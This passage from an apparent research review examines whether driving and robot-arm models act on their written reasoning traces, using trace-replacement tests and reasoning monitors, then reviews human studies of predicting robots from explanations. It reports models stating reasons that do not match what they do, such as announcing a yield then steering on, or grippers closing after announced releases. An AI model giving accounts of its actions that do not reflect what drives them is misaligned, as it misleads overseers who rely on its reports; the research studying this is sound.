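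To find out whether the text matters, one replaces the trace, keeps the images and everything else the same, and sees whether the action follows the new text. Researchers had already used such tests on text-only language models. In the notation for interventions, one compares

P(action | images, do(trace = "slow down for the pedestrian"))

with

P(action | images, do(trace = "keep going, the road is clear")).

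If the car brakes equally in both cases, the text made no difference. If its behaviour changes, the change must also fit the meaning of the text to show that the meaning mattered, because gibberish can change a network's output too.

Foutter and colleagues define full faithfulness more strictly, requiring that the images influence the action only through the trace. This is too strict for a car, because 40 tokens can't describe a bend precisely enough to steer by. A reason explains a manoeuvre if a different reason would have led to a different manoeuvre.

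A trace that fails the replacement test may still be true. The car may brake for the pedestrian without relying on the trace, and still correctly write that it is braking for the pedestrian. Checking this requires removing the pedestrian from the scene and seeing whether the car still brakes. Without that test, the stated reason is no better supported than an onlooker's guess.

### Replacing the trace in driving models

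Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, ran the replacement test on three driving models, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5, in the driving simulator CARLA. They first measured how often the speed change announced in the trace agreed with the planned change. ORION's agreement was between 74% and 100%, depending on the scene and the distance to the obstacle. Alpamayo 1.5's fell to 47% close to a crossing pedestrian, largely because it had already slowed to a crawl while its traces still announced slowing down. On agreement alone, ORION's reasons would seem more trustworthy than Alpamayo 1.5's.

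Before inserting new text, Nguyen and colleagues used the same replacement mechanism to feed each model its own trace. The planned path did not change in any of 24 experiments, so the mechanism did not affect the driving.

Of the new handwritten texts, only the one about accelerating made ORION brake more than usual on an empty road. The researchers then took a trace that ORION had written while braking and inserted it, along with two distorted versions, into an ordinary drive.

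| Text given to ORION | Steps with a shorter planned path | Average change over 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Its own braking trace | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
| The same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

So the text affected ORION's driving, but not through its meaning. At many steps, changing the general description of the scene, with remarks such as "clear weather", altered the driving, while changing the driving instruction did not.

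Alpamayo 1.5 changed its planned path according to the meaning of the text. On the same empty road, a text about a pedestrian shortened the path planned for the next two seconds by 0.35 m on average, and a text about a car shortened it by 0.39 m. A text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 m. These small differences added up when the simulation used the new text at every step. After 5.9 seconds with the text about a car, Alpamayo 1.5 was 20.1 m behind its normal position, about a third of the route's length.

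On another route, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote about speed bumps and animals that were not there, and got stuck in all four runs. When the researchers replaced its traces with the text about accelerating, it completed the route every time. Here the invented obstacles in the text were part of the reason the car stopped.

The effects were three to five times weaker in Alpamayo-R1 than in Alpamayo 1.5. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra reinforcement learning used to tie Alpamayo 1.5's actions to its traces. But Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

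The Alpamayo results may also exaggerate the role of the text. Both versions learned from real camera footage, so they may have trouble interpreting CARLA's artificial images and rely more on what they have written. When the researchers placed an obstacle on the road and inserted text about a clear road, the text's influence depended on how conspicuous the obstacle was. A result from an empty road therefore does not hold for every decision the car makes.

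### Correcting mistaken reasons

If a robot acts on its reasons, correcting a mistaken reason should improve what it does. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, tested this with a monitor that checks the robot's reasoning trace while the robot is writing it. The monitor uses the images and the unfinished text to estimate the probability that the finished trace will be correct. If the probability is too low, the monitor shifts the choice of the next word towards continuations with a better estimate. The robot's network stays the same, so any systematic difference in behaviour comes from the text.

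With Alpamayo 1.5, the share of traces that a language model judged correct rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. A different language model judged a sample of 100 scenes more strictly, but the improvement was similar, from 67.8% to 79.5%. In one scene, the car was about to turn left at a yellow arrow, but its trace cited the green light for traffic going straight and included a plan to accelerate. When this trace was replaced with a correct one, the car slowed down to stop, and the error of its best planned path fell from 8.83 m to 2.02 m.

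The researchers then let the model drive through 888 simulated scenes. The collision rate fell from 16.2% to 15.3%, which could be due to chance. In the 300 hardest scenes, where the unmodified model had strayed more than 30 m from the recorded route, collisions fell from 46 to 32 (15.33% to 10.67%).

The lower collision rate is good evidence that the text influenced the driving, but weaker evidence that correct reasons prevented the collisions. The corrected traces contained 6,066 statements about braking, up from 2,701. A car that brakes more often may hit fewer things even if its stated reasons are wrong, and a control with braking statements inserted at random would have tested this. Karnik and colleagues also tried choosing the best of four complete traces, which raised correctness to 85.9% but left the collision rate in the hard scenes unchanged at 15.33%.

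The result was different for DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm. The monitor raised the accuracy of the model's statements about whether the gripper was holding something from 69.3% to 90.2%, and of its statements about what to do next from 68.8% to 85.9%. But the model's success rate over 1,509 attempts fell from 78.86% to 78.26%. The corrections turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

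Karnik and colleagues compared the grasps and releases announced in the robot's trace with the movement of the gripper's fingers over the next ten steps. The fingers moved in the announced direction 9.0% of the time and in the opposite direction 14.9% of the time. In the remaining cases they moved by 2 mm or less. Some of those cases may be harmless, since a robot can announce a grasp while it is still reaching for the object. The opposite movements are harder to explain this way. After an announced release, the gripper closed almost three times as often as it opened.

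They also replaced the traces outright in 100 attempts:

| Text given to DeepThinkVLA | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Its own trace | 86% |
| A correct trace | 89% |
| Its own trace with the actions reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| No text | 91% |

With 100 attempts, the test could have missed a difference of up to about ten percentage points. But a robot that does what its text says should fail far more often when the actions in that text are reversed, and there was no sign of that. Editing the text did have some effect: the gripper's commands changed in 19% to 27% of the edited steps, even when the new text was gibberish. As in ORION, the edits changed the robot's actions but did not make them follow the new text. DeepThinkVLA had also gone through reinforcement learning meant to make its actions depend on its reasoning, so such training does not guarantee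 that they will.

### Changing the scene

A trace that cites a cyclist also makes a claim about the cyclist, and changing the scene tests that claim. Foutter and colleagues did this with a model they had trained to be more consistent. Its reward came partly from a critic called Pinocchio, a network that checks five links:

- whether the scene description fits the images
- whether the justification follows from the description
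- whether the decision follows from the justification
- whether the path carries out the decision
- whether the path fits the justification

Pinocchio was trained on judgements by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which matched the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link. In about 20,000 German driving scenes, 61.4% of the new model's outputs passed all five checks, compared with 43.4% for a model whose reward depended only on its path. The new model's average path error was slightly larger, at 4.32 m compared with 4.17 m. Gemini also judged these outputs, so part of the gain may reflect Gemini's own biases.

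The researchers then used Gemini to edit hazards into 66 scenes, such as a fire, an oncoming vehicle in the wrong lane or a falling cyclist. An output passed if the model recognised the hazard, changed its path appropriately and gave the hazard as the reason. Their model passed in 7.6% of cases and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6%. These low scores matter more than the difference between them, which is about five scenes against three and could easily be due to chance. In one scene with an added cyclist, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield, then steered without slowing down. But none of the models had trained on generated images, and they might respond better to real hazards.

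In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) described changes to a scene in words. They sorted what a car can see by its causal role. At a junction, a green light is active if it is the reason the car is driving on. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb is dormant and would matter only after stepping out, while a parked car at the roadside is a distractor. They asked 13 models 7,285 questions, such as whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red. For 1,000 such changes, they also compared the path a model planned with a reference path.

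The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four models did worse than guessing. Models that answered more questions correctly did not plan better paths for the changed scenes. Some paths hardly differed from the originals, and others changed far too much. A correct answer that the car would stop at a red light is therefore poor evidence that the car would actually stop.

This test is somewhat unfair to the models, because the text described a red light while the images still showed a green one, and a car should perhaps trust its cameras over text. The reference paths also came from a language model with software checks, because the altered situations were never driven and so could not be recorded.

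Yu and colleagues describe a related experiment in which Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed the sensor data of Alpamayo-R1. The path deviated 5.3 times as much when the reasoning trace changed as when it did not. A changed trace may therefore be a useful warning of a larger deviation, but the disturbed data could have altered the trace and the path separately.

### Making the action match the text

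A mismatch between the text and the action can be worth detecting even when nobody knows whether the text caused the action. Yu and colleagues compared 150 traces from Alpamayo 1.5 with the images and the planned paths. They rejected 50 traces as unreliable, 43 of them because they mentioned something the images did not support. Of the 75 traces about keeping to the lane, 61 were reliable, compared with only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes. Among the 100 reliable traces, 26 described a manoeuvre that was not in the planned path, so 74 of the original 150 were both reliable and consistent with the path. That share may be higher in ordinary traffic, because the researchers chose the scenes for variety.

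Detecting a mismatch automatically is harder than it looks, because the result can depend on what the movement is measured against. In the example with the bin, the car had announced a nudge to the left but ended up 6.58 m to the right of the line it had been heading along, because the road bent to the right. Measured from the middle of the lane, the car had moved from 0.96 m right to 0.54 m left, as announced.

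Yu and colleagues used language models to compare each trace with its path. Without information about the lane, Claude Opus 5.5 found 18 of the 26 mismatches and raised 15 false alarms. With that information, it found 21 and raised 4 false alarms. Of the 26 mismatched paths, 7 were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. Such a monitor can therefore help with safety, but it can't show that the car acted for the reason it gave.

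Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, make a robot arm carry out its written plan. In their example, the robot plans to pick up a can of soup, but its actions would grasp the cream cheese instead. Their system samples several sequences of actions, simulates the result of each, and has a vision-language model choose the one that best fits the plan. This improved performance by up to 15% over earlier methods on tasks that combine skills in new ways.

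The plan then helps cause the action by design, since a different plan would lead the system to choose a different sequence. The system resembles the ShopWorld planner, whose explanations are accurate by construction, but it depends on a good simulator and a good judge. If all the sampled sequences end with the cream cheese, the system cannot follow the plan.

Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PARC*, try to train the network so that its actions depend on the reasons it states. Their method, ARC, uses text traces that describe the present state, why it matters, the effect the robot should bring about and the action that should achieve it. They measured attention, the weight a network gives to each part of its input. The part of the network that produces actions gave little attention to the text with two older kinds of trace, and much more with ARC traces.

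Attention is weaker evidence than an intervention, as Puthumanaillam and colleagues acknowledge. A network can attend to a text and still produce the action it would have produced from the images alone. When π0.5, a widely used model for robot arms, had trained only on correct traces, its actions hardly changed when the researchers gave it conflicting traces for the same images.

They therefore replaced about 5% of the training traces with ones that contradicted the demonstrated action, and penalised π0.5 for staying close to that action:

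penalty = max(0, m − d)²

Here d is the distance between the predicted and demonstrated actions, and m is the distance at which the penalty ends. The penalty trains the model to predict an action different from the demonstrated one when the trace contradicts the demonstration. Any sufficiently different action avoids the penalty, so a separate test is needed to check whether the new action is the one the trace describes. Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, which has a larger language component, already produced different actions for conflicting traces, and the penalty gave it no measurable benefit.

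ARC raised the success rate of π0.5 from 28.0% to 45.3% on a standard set of simulated tasks, and by 82.2 percentage points on a set of reasoning tasks with a real robot arm. Because the built-in language components write traces less reliably, a separate vision-language model writes them while the robot works, so each trace is an instruction from one model to another. It can explain what the arm was trying to achieve, but not why the vision-language model gave that instruction.

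### From one trace to the next scene

Suppose a car states that it is slowing down for a pedestrian, and a passenger expects it to do the same at the next crossing where there is a pedestrian. The prediction relies on the car generating a similar reason there and acting on it. Replacing the written trace tests only whether the car acts on the reason.

An intervention test may not find a similar reason in a driving model, because the model writes a new trace every time it plans, whereas the ShopWorld robot's objectives stay in force from one trip to the next. Karnik and colleagues trained their monitor on scenes in which a model had contradicted itself about the same images. They had made its word choice more random than usual, but Nguyen and colleagues also report that Alpamayo can switch between turning left and turning right from one step to the next. A single trace may therefore express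 a passing choice of words rather than a lasting objective.

The replacement tests give no support for predicting the actions of ORION or DeepThinkVLA from a stated purpose. When Alpamayo 1.5 produces a trace about braking for a car or a pedestrian, that is some reason to expect it to slow down in the next few seconds. Its traces about changing lanes are less trustworthy, because most of those that Yu and colleagues checked were unreliable. Predicting what it will do at another crossing would also require tests with the pedestrian present and absent, and the edited scenes suggest that it often fails to respond to unfamiliar hazards.

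The replacement test requires access to the text after the model has written it and before the model acts. Nguyen and colleagues had that access because they could download the models. For a commercial robot with a closed model, only the manufacturer can run the test. Alpamayo's results are no substitute, because even an update to the same model can change the result, as it did between Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5.

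## Experiments in which people predict the robot

To test whether people who hear a robot's stated reason can predict what the robot will do in new situations, researchers ask them for predictions and compare these with what it does. Replacing the stated reason can show only whether it influenced the action.

### Measuring predictive gain

Written as a formula, the predictive gain from an explanation is:

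gain = A(with) − A(without)

Here A is the share of correct predictions. If people get 60 of 100 predictions right without the explanation and 72 right with it, the gain is 12 percentage points.

The figure of 72% means little without the 60%. If the robot can only go left or right, random guessing is right 50% of the time. If the robot's job is obvious, most people will guess that it will drive to the ball, and they may be right 75% of the time without an explanation. In that case, an explanation that leaves them at 72% has made their predictions slightly worse. The people without the explanation should also see everything else the others see, including the robot's earlier trips. Otherwise the measured gain will include what people could have learned just by watching the robot.

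Researchers can question the same people before and after the explanation, but some people will do better the second time because they have had longer to think. Using separate groups avoids this problem but requires more people. With 100 independent predictions in each group, the margin of error on a 12-point gain is about 13 points, so the gain could be due to chance. With 400 in each group, the margin falls to about 6.5 points.

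A high baseline leaves little room for improvement. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (A(with) − A(without)) / (1 − A(without))

In the example, the normalised gain is 0.12 / 0.40, or 30%. An explanation that raises accuracy from 90% to 93% has the same normalised gain.

*Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) shows how much a high prediction score depends on what people are asked to predict. In its user study, a simulated robot announced steps of its plan, and people who could see the objects and exit doors predicted the plan. When the robot announced the most informative steps first, people's predictions were right 85% of the time after hearing a fifth of the plan, about two actions. However, the announced steps were part of the answer and the predictions concerned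 the same scene, so people who could predict the rest of the plan may still be unable to predict what the robot will do another day.

### Choosing examples that reveal an objective

People can learn a robot's objective by watching it act in well-chosen situations. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, tried this with a simulated self-driving car. The car balances distance from other cars against acceleration, steady speed, turning and progress towards its goal. People don't know how much weight it gives to each, and they can't learn this by watching it on an empty road, because cautious and aggressive cars drive alike there. If another car is in the lane it wants to join, an aggressive car speeds up and cuts in front, while a cautious one brakes and merges behind.

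The researchers' program chose examples from 21,216 highway situations. It started with many weightings that a person might attribute to the car and worked out how the car would drive under each. It then picked the situation in which the car's actual driving counted most strongly against the wrong weightings. It repeated this until further examples no longer helped or it had chosen ten.

Which examples the program should show depends on how precisely people can reason. A perfect reasoner needs only one, because the program can find a situation in which every wrong weighting would lead to a slightly different path. People can't see such small differences. Huang and colleagues therefore tried five models of an imprecise learner, including one in which the learner rejects a weighting only if its path would be visibly far from the one shown.

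After the examples, participants saw six new situations with four possible paths in each, picked the path they thought the car would take and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The rating was added to their score if they were right and subtracted if they were wrong. Scores were highest with examples chosen for the learner who compares visible distances. These examples led to higher scores than the single example chosen for a perfect reasoner (p = 0.025, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good). But Huang and colleagues picked the best of their five models after seeing the scores, so the result looks stronger than it is.

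Eight random drives worked almost as well as the chosen examples (p = 0.23). A likely reason is that people who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to think it would always merge in front. When the correct prediction was that it would merge behind, they did worse than people who had seen no merging. The number of examples had no effect on the scores.

Huang and colleagues then added examples until each type of manoeuvre appeared at least once, and the chosen examples now beat the random drives (p = 0.049). That is a narrow result after so many comparisons. A spoken explanation could easily cause the mistake that the added examples were meant to correct. For instance, "I sped up to get in front" may be true of one merge, but a passenger who hears only that may expect the car to do it every time.

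### Surprising the learner

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, began a series of similar experiments in small grid worlds. In one, a delivery robot weighs mud against extra steps, as the taxi did. The researchers found no strong effect from ordering the demonstrations from easy to hard, which they had expected to help people learn. People did better on hard tests when the demonstrations had little visual clutter and each picture closely resembled the one before, which made the new patch of mud that changed the route stand out.

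They also found a way to estimate how hard a test is. If the robot would take the same route under almost any penalty for mud, a person can predict the route with only a vague idea of the penalty. If only a narrow range of penalties leads to that route, the person needs to know the penalty quite precisely.

The next study, *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered what the learner already believes. Someone who has seen the robot take a detour of two extra steps to avoid mud might expect it to take a detour of four extra steps too. If the robot treats crossing the mud as only as bad as three extra steps, the most useful next demonstration shows it driving through the mud instead of taking the longer detour. The program therefore samples penalties for mud that the person might believe in, works out what the person would expect in each possible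 demonstration, and chooses the demonstration that would most reduce the range of beliefs.

The researchers recruited 216 people and showed them five to seven demonstrations of a robot in each of three grid worlds. They told participants which features mattered but not how much, and disguised mud and other objects as coloured shapes so that nobody could rely on common sense. Participants then drew the route they expected the robot to take in six new grids per world. They got 86% of the easy tests right, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones.

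Surprising demonstrations raised accuracy on hard tests from 37% to 44% but lowered it on easy ones from 90% to 83%. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, and people found these demonstrations more tiring. The researchers suspect that the first few demonstrations were too far from what people expected. A robot that explains only its borderline decisions may therefore leave people worse at predicting its ordinary ones.

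### Tests and feedback

Teachers normally check whether a pupil has understood before they move on. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* adds such checks in a loop:

1. The program shows demonstrations about one point, such as the cost of mud.
2. It asks the person to draw the robot's route in a new grid.
3. If the answer is wrong, it shows the correct route beside the person's.
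4. It gives a simple extra demonstration of the point the person missed, then sets further tests until the person gets one right.

The program also estimates what the person believes, keeping a probability for each of many candidate weightings. A demonstration lowers the probability of weightings that conflict with it but doesn't rule them out, because the person may have misunderstood. A wrong answer on a test is evidence of such a misunderstanding, and the program uses it to choose the next example.

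The study measured regret, which is how much worse the person's predicted route is than the robot's real one by the robot's own standards. Suppose crossing mud carries a penalty of three steps, and the robot takes a six-step route around it. If the person predicts the direct four-step route through the mud, the predicted route scores 4 + 3 = 7 and the real one scores 6, so the regret is 1. A count of correct answers would treat all wrong predictions alike, but regret is smaller when the predicted route is nearly as good as the real one.

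The researchers compared three groups of 68 people, with the same median number of demonstrations and tests in each.

| Teaching | Average regret (study's own scale) |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations chosen in advance | 0.42 |
| With tests and corrections | 0.29 |
| With tests, corrections and extra lessons | 0.24 |

The full loop reduced regret by 43% compared with demonstrations alone (p = 0.027). The middle group did not differ significantly from either of the others. Most of the improvement came from a world in which the robot could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for each further step. There, the full loop cut regret from 0.62 to 0.33. Whether the skateboard is worth fetching depends on how far away it is and how far the robot has to go afterwards. The delivery world was easier and left less room for improvement.

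People's ratings of their own understanding did not differ between the groups (p = 0.41). A questionnaire would have missed the improvement.

These experiments compare ways of teaching, and every participant received some teaching. They therefore provide evidence that one set of lessons worked better than another, but they can't measure how much the lessons improved people's predictions compared with no lessons.

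### Learning from wrong examples

Narayan, in a thesis dated May 2025 and posted in August 2026, used the same lessons to test two more ideas from classroom research. Pupils often learn better if they explain their reasoning, or if they have to find and correct someone else's mistake. The study had 39 participants, who learned about the taxi robot on a grid of four by three squares and the skateboard robot on a grid of six by five. All of them saw the same demonstrations and the same test grids. What they had to do in the tests differed:

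- 14 people predicted the robot's route.
- 13 predicted the route and explained their prediction in writing.
- 12 saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, and then gave and explained the right one.

The wrong routes came from mistakes that people had often made in the closed-loop study. After the lessons, everyone predicted the robots' routes in new grids, and 30 people came back 24 to 36 hours later for another round. The later round is valuable because someone who buys a robot needs to remember how it behaves for longer than one session.

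Narayan predicted that the group with wrong examples would do best and the group that only made predictions would do worst. The thesis tested six hypotheses, and the data supported none of them.

| Measure on which the groups should have differed | p |
|---|---|
| Correct predictions, same day / later | 0.528 / 0.873 |
| Regret, same day / later | 0.695 / 0.927 |
| Change in correct predictions between the rounds | 0.590 |
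| Change in regret between the rounds | 0.234 |
| Rated improvement in understanding | 0.252 |
| Rated mental effort | 0.352 |

The abstract nevertheless reports that wrong examples and written reasoning improve how well people remember a policy, based on trends that were not statistically significant. On average, people who only made predictions got fewer right in the later round, while the other two groups got more right. The group that explained its predictions had the largest fall in regret, but only 8 of its 13 members came back, compared with 12 of 14 and 10 of 12 in the other groups. Those who returned may have been the keenest, and with so few people, one or two could produce the whole trend.

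A lack of significant differences does not show that the methods are useless. Narayan estimates that such a study needs at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40. The study did detect a large effect, with people predicting the taxi much better than the skateboard robot on the first day.

Two coders sorted 363 of the written explanations by type of reasoning, and agreed on 78% of those they had both read. Of the 25 people who wrote explanations, 15 mostly reasoned about what the robot would gain and lose. One of them judged that a detour to a recharge station would use more energy than the station gave back. Four people mostly restated the task, three mostly wrote about how confused or confident they were, and one fitted no category. The other two copied earlier demonstrations, and one of them wrote, "I simply followed the demonstration I was given previously."

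Participants who reasoned about costs and rewards generally predicted best, although the one participant who fit no category did better on some measures. This fits the idea that knowing a robot's objective helps people predict new cases more than remembering an action does. But the comparison groups contained between one and four people. Participants were also not assigned a way of reasoning, so people who are good at such puzzles may be more likely to think in terms of costs.

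### Predicting the next move from an explanation in words

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues is closer to the everyday case, in which a person hears an explanation and has to act on it. Participants watched the simulated rescue robots move through a building and predicted the next move. They then read an explanation of what the robot had just done and predicted again. GPT-4 wrote some of the explanations from the decision tree that copies the robot's policy, and some from samples of behaviour. A human expert wrote others, and the rest only listed the tree's questions.

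People predicted significantly better with GPT-4's explanations based on the tree than with none. The size of the effect is unclear because the odds ratio for this comparison is 4.0 in the main text and 14.15 in the appendix. The odds of a correct prediction are the number of correct predictions for each wrong one. If people had been right 60% of the time without an explanation, their odds would have been 1.5. An odds ratio of 4.0 would then raise their accuracy to about 86%, and one of 14.15 to over 95%.

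In both sets of figures, people predicted no better with the explanations based on samples than with no explanation, and perhaps worse. People had shown no clear preference between the two kinds of explanation, so asking users which was more helpful could easily have led someone to choose the kind that didn't help them predict.

Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between explanations based on the tree and those by the human expert, but only 16 pairs of answers counted towards that comparison, too few to conclude that the two are equally good. People made their first prediction without an explanation and their second with one, so the second look at the problem may have inflated the gain over no explanation. The second look can't account for the advantage over explanations based on samples, because people also read those before a second prediction.

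People had to predict the next step of a trip they were already watching, which tests whether they understood what the robot was doing at that moment. Moving the robot to another building, where the same objective might require a different route, would better test whether they understood its purpose.

### Forecasting whether a robot will succeed

In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how people predict the outcomes of tasks given to general-purpose robot models, which try to carry out almost any request. They recruited 112 people and used data from 101. Each participant saw 16 requests to real robot arms, such as moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator door, with a photograph taken before the robot moved.

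Different requests came with different combinations of four types of information:

- the robot's estimate of its success rate
- its estimate of how it might fail
- its past success rate on a similar task
- a description of how it had failed on a similar task

Participants rated their confidence that the robot would succeed, then watched a video of it succeeding or failing. The researchers chose the video at random, with the chance of showing a success equal to the robot's real success rate.

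Only the estimated success rate significantly improved the forecasts, to 61.9% correct. But the robots succeeded on average about 66% of the time, so someone who always predicted success would have done about as well, or slightly better. The "estimates" were also the robots' real success rates, whereas a robot that has to estimate its chances on an unfamiliar task will often be wrong.

The study may underestimate how accurate people's forecasts were, because Sheidlower and colleagues never asked for a plain yes or no. They counted "agree" and "strongly agree" on the confidence question as a prediction of success and every other answer, including "neutral", as a prediction of failure. Someone who thought success slightly more likely than not might well have chosen "neutral".

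Each type of information made people feel better able to judge the robot, including the three that did not improve their forecasts. A description of a likely failure, such as grasping the wrong bottle, might help someone decide where to stand or what to move out of the way, even if it doesn't change the odds of success. But the study did not ask people to predict how the robot would fail.

A success rate also gives neither a causal nor a purposive explanation of the robot's behaviour. A robot that succeeds four times in five may fail because the tea slips from its gripper or because it mistakes another bottle for the tea. A person can use the rate to predict how often the robot will succeed at the same task, but needs to know the cause of the failures to judge whether a different bottle would be safer.

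### What language models reveal about the measure

Researchers have measured predictive gain much more often for language models that only answer questions than for robots. These models have no body and their explanations concern text, so the results don't carry over to robots, but they are useful for judging the method.

Mayne and colleagues asked 18 language models to make decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Other language models then predicted the original model's decision in a similar case that differed in one or two details. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model, which was 11% to 36.5% of the possible gain. A model's own explanations helped more than those from a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This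 suggests that a system's explanation of its own decision can contain information that an outsider's explanation would miss.

Averages can hide harmful explanations. In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, all five predicting models were wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, saying that it should not actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who had believed its explanation would have predicted that it would continue again.

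All the predictors in that study were language models, and people may benefit much less. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested both language models and people. The 28 human participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without seeing its explanation and then after seeing it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct answers in 700. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38.

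People therefore became much more confident but barely more accurate. This could be dangerous with a robot, because someone who is confident about where it will go may stop watching it. One participant correctly predicted GPT-4's answer about how dangerous police work is, but switched to a wrong prediction after reading the explanation of its previous answer, which compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question.

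In the same study, strong language models gained about 15 points and weak ones about 31. The procedure may explain part of this difference from people. People always made a guess, but the models had to decide whether they could infer the answer, so part of their gain may have come from declining less often. Still, replacing human participants with language models would have given a far more favourable result.

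Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), found a further problem when they had language models predict how another model would classify texts, such as short biographies by the profession of the person described. The predicting models could often do this without any explanation, by classifying the text themselves. Given only a task description and the class names, they scored above 70% on several sets of texts, and adding explanations changed few of their answers.

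Replacing the names with labels such as "Class 1" prevents this shortcut but creates another. The explanation that did best in that version of the test only revealed which profession each label stood for, and contained no information about how the model made its decisions.

People can take the first shortcut with robots by assuming that the robot will do what they would do. Most people will say that a rescue robot helps when it finds a victim, because they would help. A correct answer then comes from common sense about rescue and is little evidence that the explanation was useful. Poché and colleagues recommend including more cases in which the model makes mistakes. The equivalent for robots is to test people on situations where the robot does something they would not do, such as when the fixed-route rescue robot passes a victim.

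### From small grids to real rooms

Grid worlds are useful for such tests because the researchers know the robot's exact objective and can tell which prediction is correct. They can also show every participant the same examples, and disguise mud as a yellow square so that participants cannot use common sense to get the right answer. If a method of explanation fails on a grid of twelve squares, there is little reason to expect it to succeed in a cluttered kitchen. The 40% accuracy on hard tests is concerning because those robots' objectives involved only three things, and participants knew what they were.

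That last condition is the most artificial. In the grid worlds, people only had to work out how large a penalty the robot assigned to mud. The owner of a kitchen robot may not know that reflections on the floor affect its choices, and until the owner discovers this, skill in weighing trade-offs won't help. The grid robots also planned perfectly from correct maps. Real robots misjudge distances and drop things, so a person who understands the objective may still predict the wrong result.

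Participants also sat at a screen with time to think, and a wrong prediction had no consequences for them. A nurse who meets a delivery robot at a corner has a second or two, and a mistake can have consequences. A method that improves predictions from 60% to 72% on a screen might help more in the corridor, where people have little else to go on, or less, because they have no time to recall what they learned. The experiments can be used to rank teaching methods under the conditions tested, but not to estimate how much a method would improve predictions in the corridor.

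None of these experiments combined a spoken purpose, an unfamiliar place and a group that received no explanation. A simple experiment with the household robot could do so. One group would hear "To find the ball", another would hear that the camera had registered something rolling into the corner, and a third would hear no explanation. All three would then see a new room in which the ball lies still on the left and a cat runs to the right. People who heard the purpose should expect the robot to go left, while those who heard about the camera may well expect it to follow the cat.

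## Surveys of what people ask and prefer

When a parent asks why the household robot went to the corner, the robot could truthfully mention the ball, the camera, its job, the charged battery and the dry floor, but the parent wants only one or two of these. Researchers have asked people what they would want to know from a robot and which answers they prefer, to find out which causes and purposes are relevant, and to whom.

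### The questions people would ask

Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, collected 1,893 questions from 100 people. Each person watched four or five short videos of robots doing housework, such as folding clothes or filling a dishwasher, and read two lists of what a robot had done while its owner was out. They wrote down questions they would want the robot to answer and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5. One researcher sorted the questions into 12 categories. A second researcher sorted a sample of 96 again and agreed on 79% of them. Six of the categories bear most closely on explaining and predicting behaviour:

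| Subject of the question | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Details of what the robot did | 21.4% | "What kind of ingredients did you put in the salad?" |
| What the robot can do | 12.6% | "Can you wash the dishes for me too?" |
| How well the task went | 10.7% | "Is it cooked enough to be safe to eat?" |
| Why the robot did something | 9.8% | "Why did you put the eggs in the fridge?" |
| Possible problems | 6.1% | "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" |
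| Future actions | 4.3% | "Will you dry the dishes after washing them?" |

The small share of questions about future actions understates people's interest in what the robot will do. One participant asked why the robot had put the tools away where it did, "so next time I can find them". Wachowiak and colleagues counted this as a why-question, but the participant wanted the reason in order to predict where the tools would be. Answering the question about dropped clothing also requires a prediction, because the situation has not yet happened.

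Questions about possible problems had the highest average importance, at 4.01. Why-questions came second from last, at 3.58, just above questions about the robot's beliefs, feelings and opinions. Most research on explainable robots deals with why-questions, so it may be neglecting the answers people value most. An engineer could answer some of the other questions with the same tools, for example by rerunning the robot's planner with a shirt on the floor to see what the robot would do.

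What people ask depends on what they already know. Questions about the details of what the robot did made up 36% of those asked about the written lists but 16% of those asked about the videos, in which people could see the details. People with little experience of robots asked more about such details than experienced people (23.3% against 15.7%) and less about possible problems. Only 28% of the why-questions named an alternative, so a robot would often have to guess which alternative the person had in mind.

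The shares might be different in a real home. Participants had instructions to ask questions that require the robot to explain itself, and they saw each robot do a task only once, mostly without a mistake. A family that had lived with a robot for a month would probably ask less about its abilities and more about why it departed from its routine.

### Purposes and mechanisms in driving

A why-question can have both a purposive and a causal answer. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, compared how people rate the two. They showed 54 people short animations of traffic from above, taken from a set of 14, and asked for four texts about the blue car in each:

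- a description of what the car did
- an explanation of why it chose these actions over others to reach its goal (purpose)
- an explanation of how the scene influenced it (mechanism)
- changes to the scene that would have made it act differently (counterfactual)

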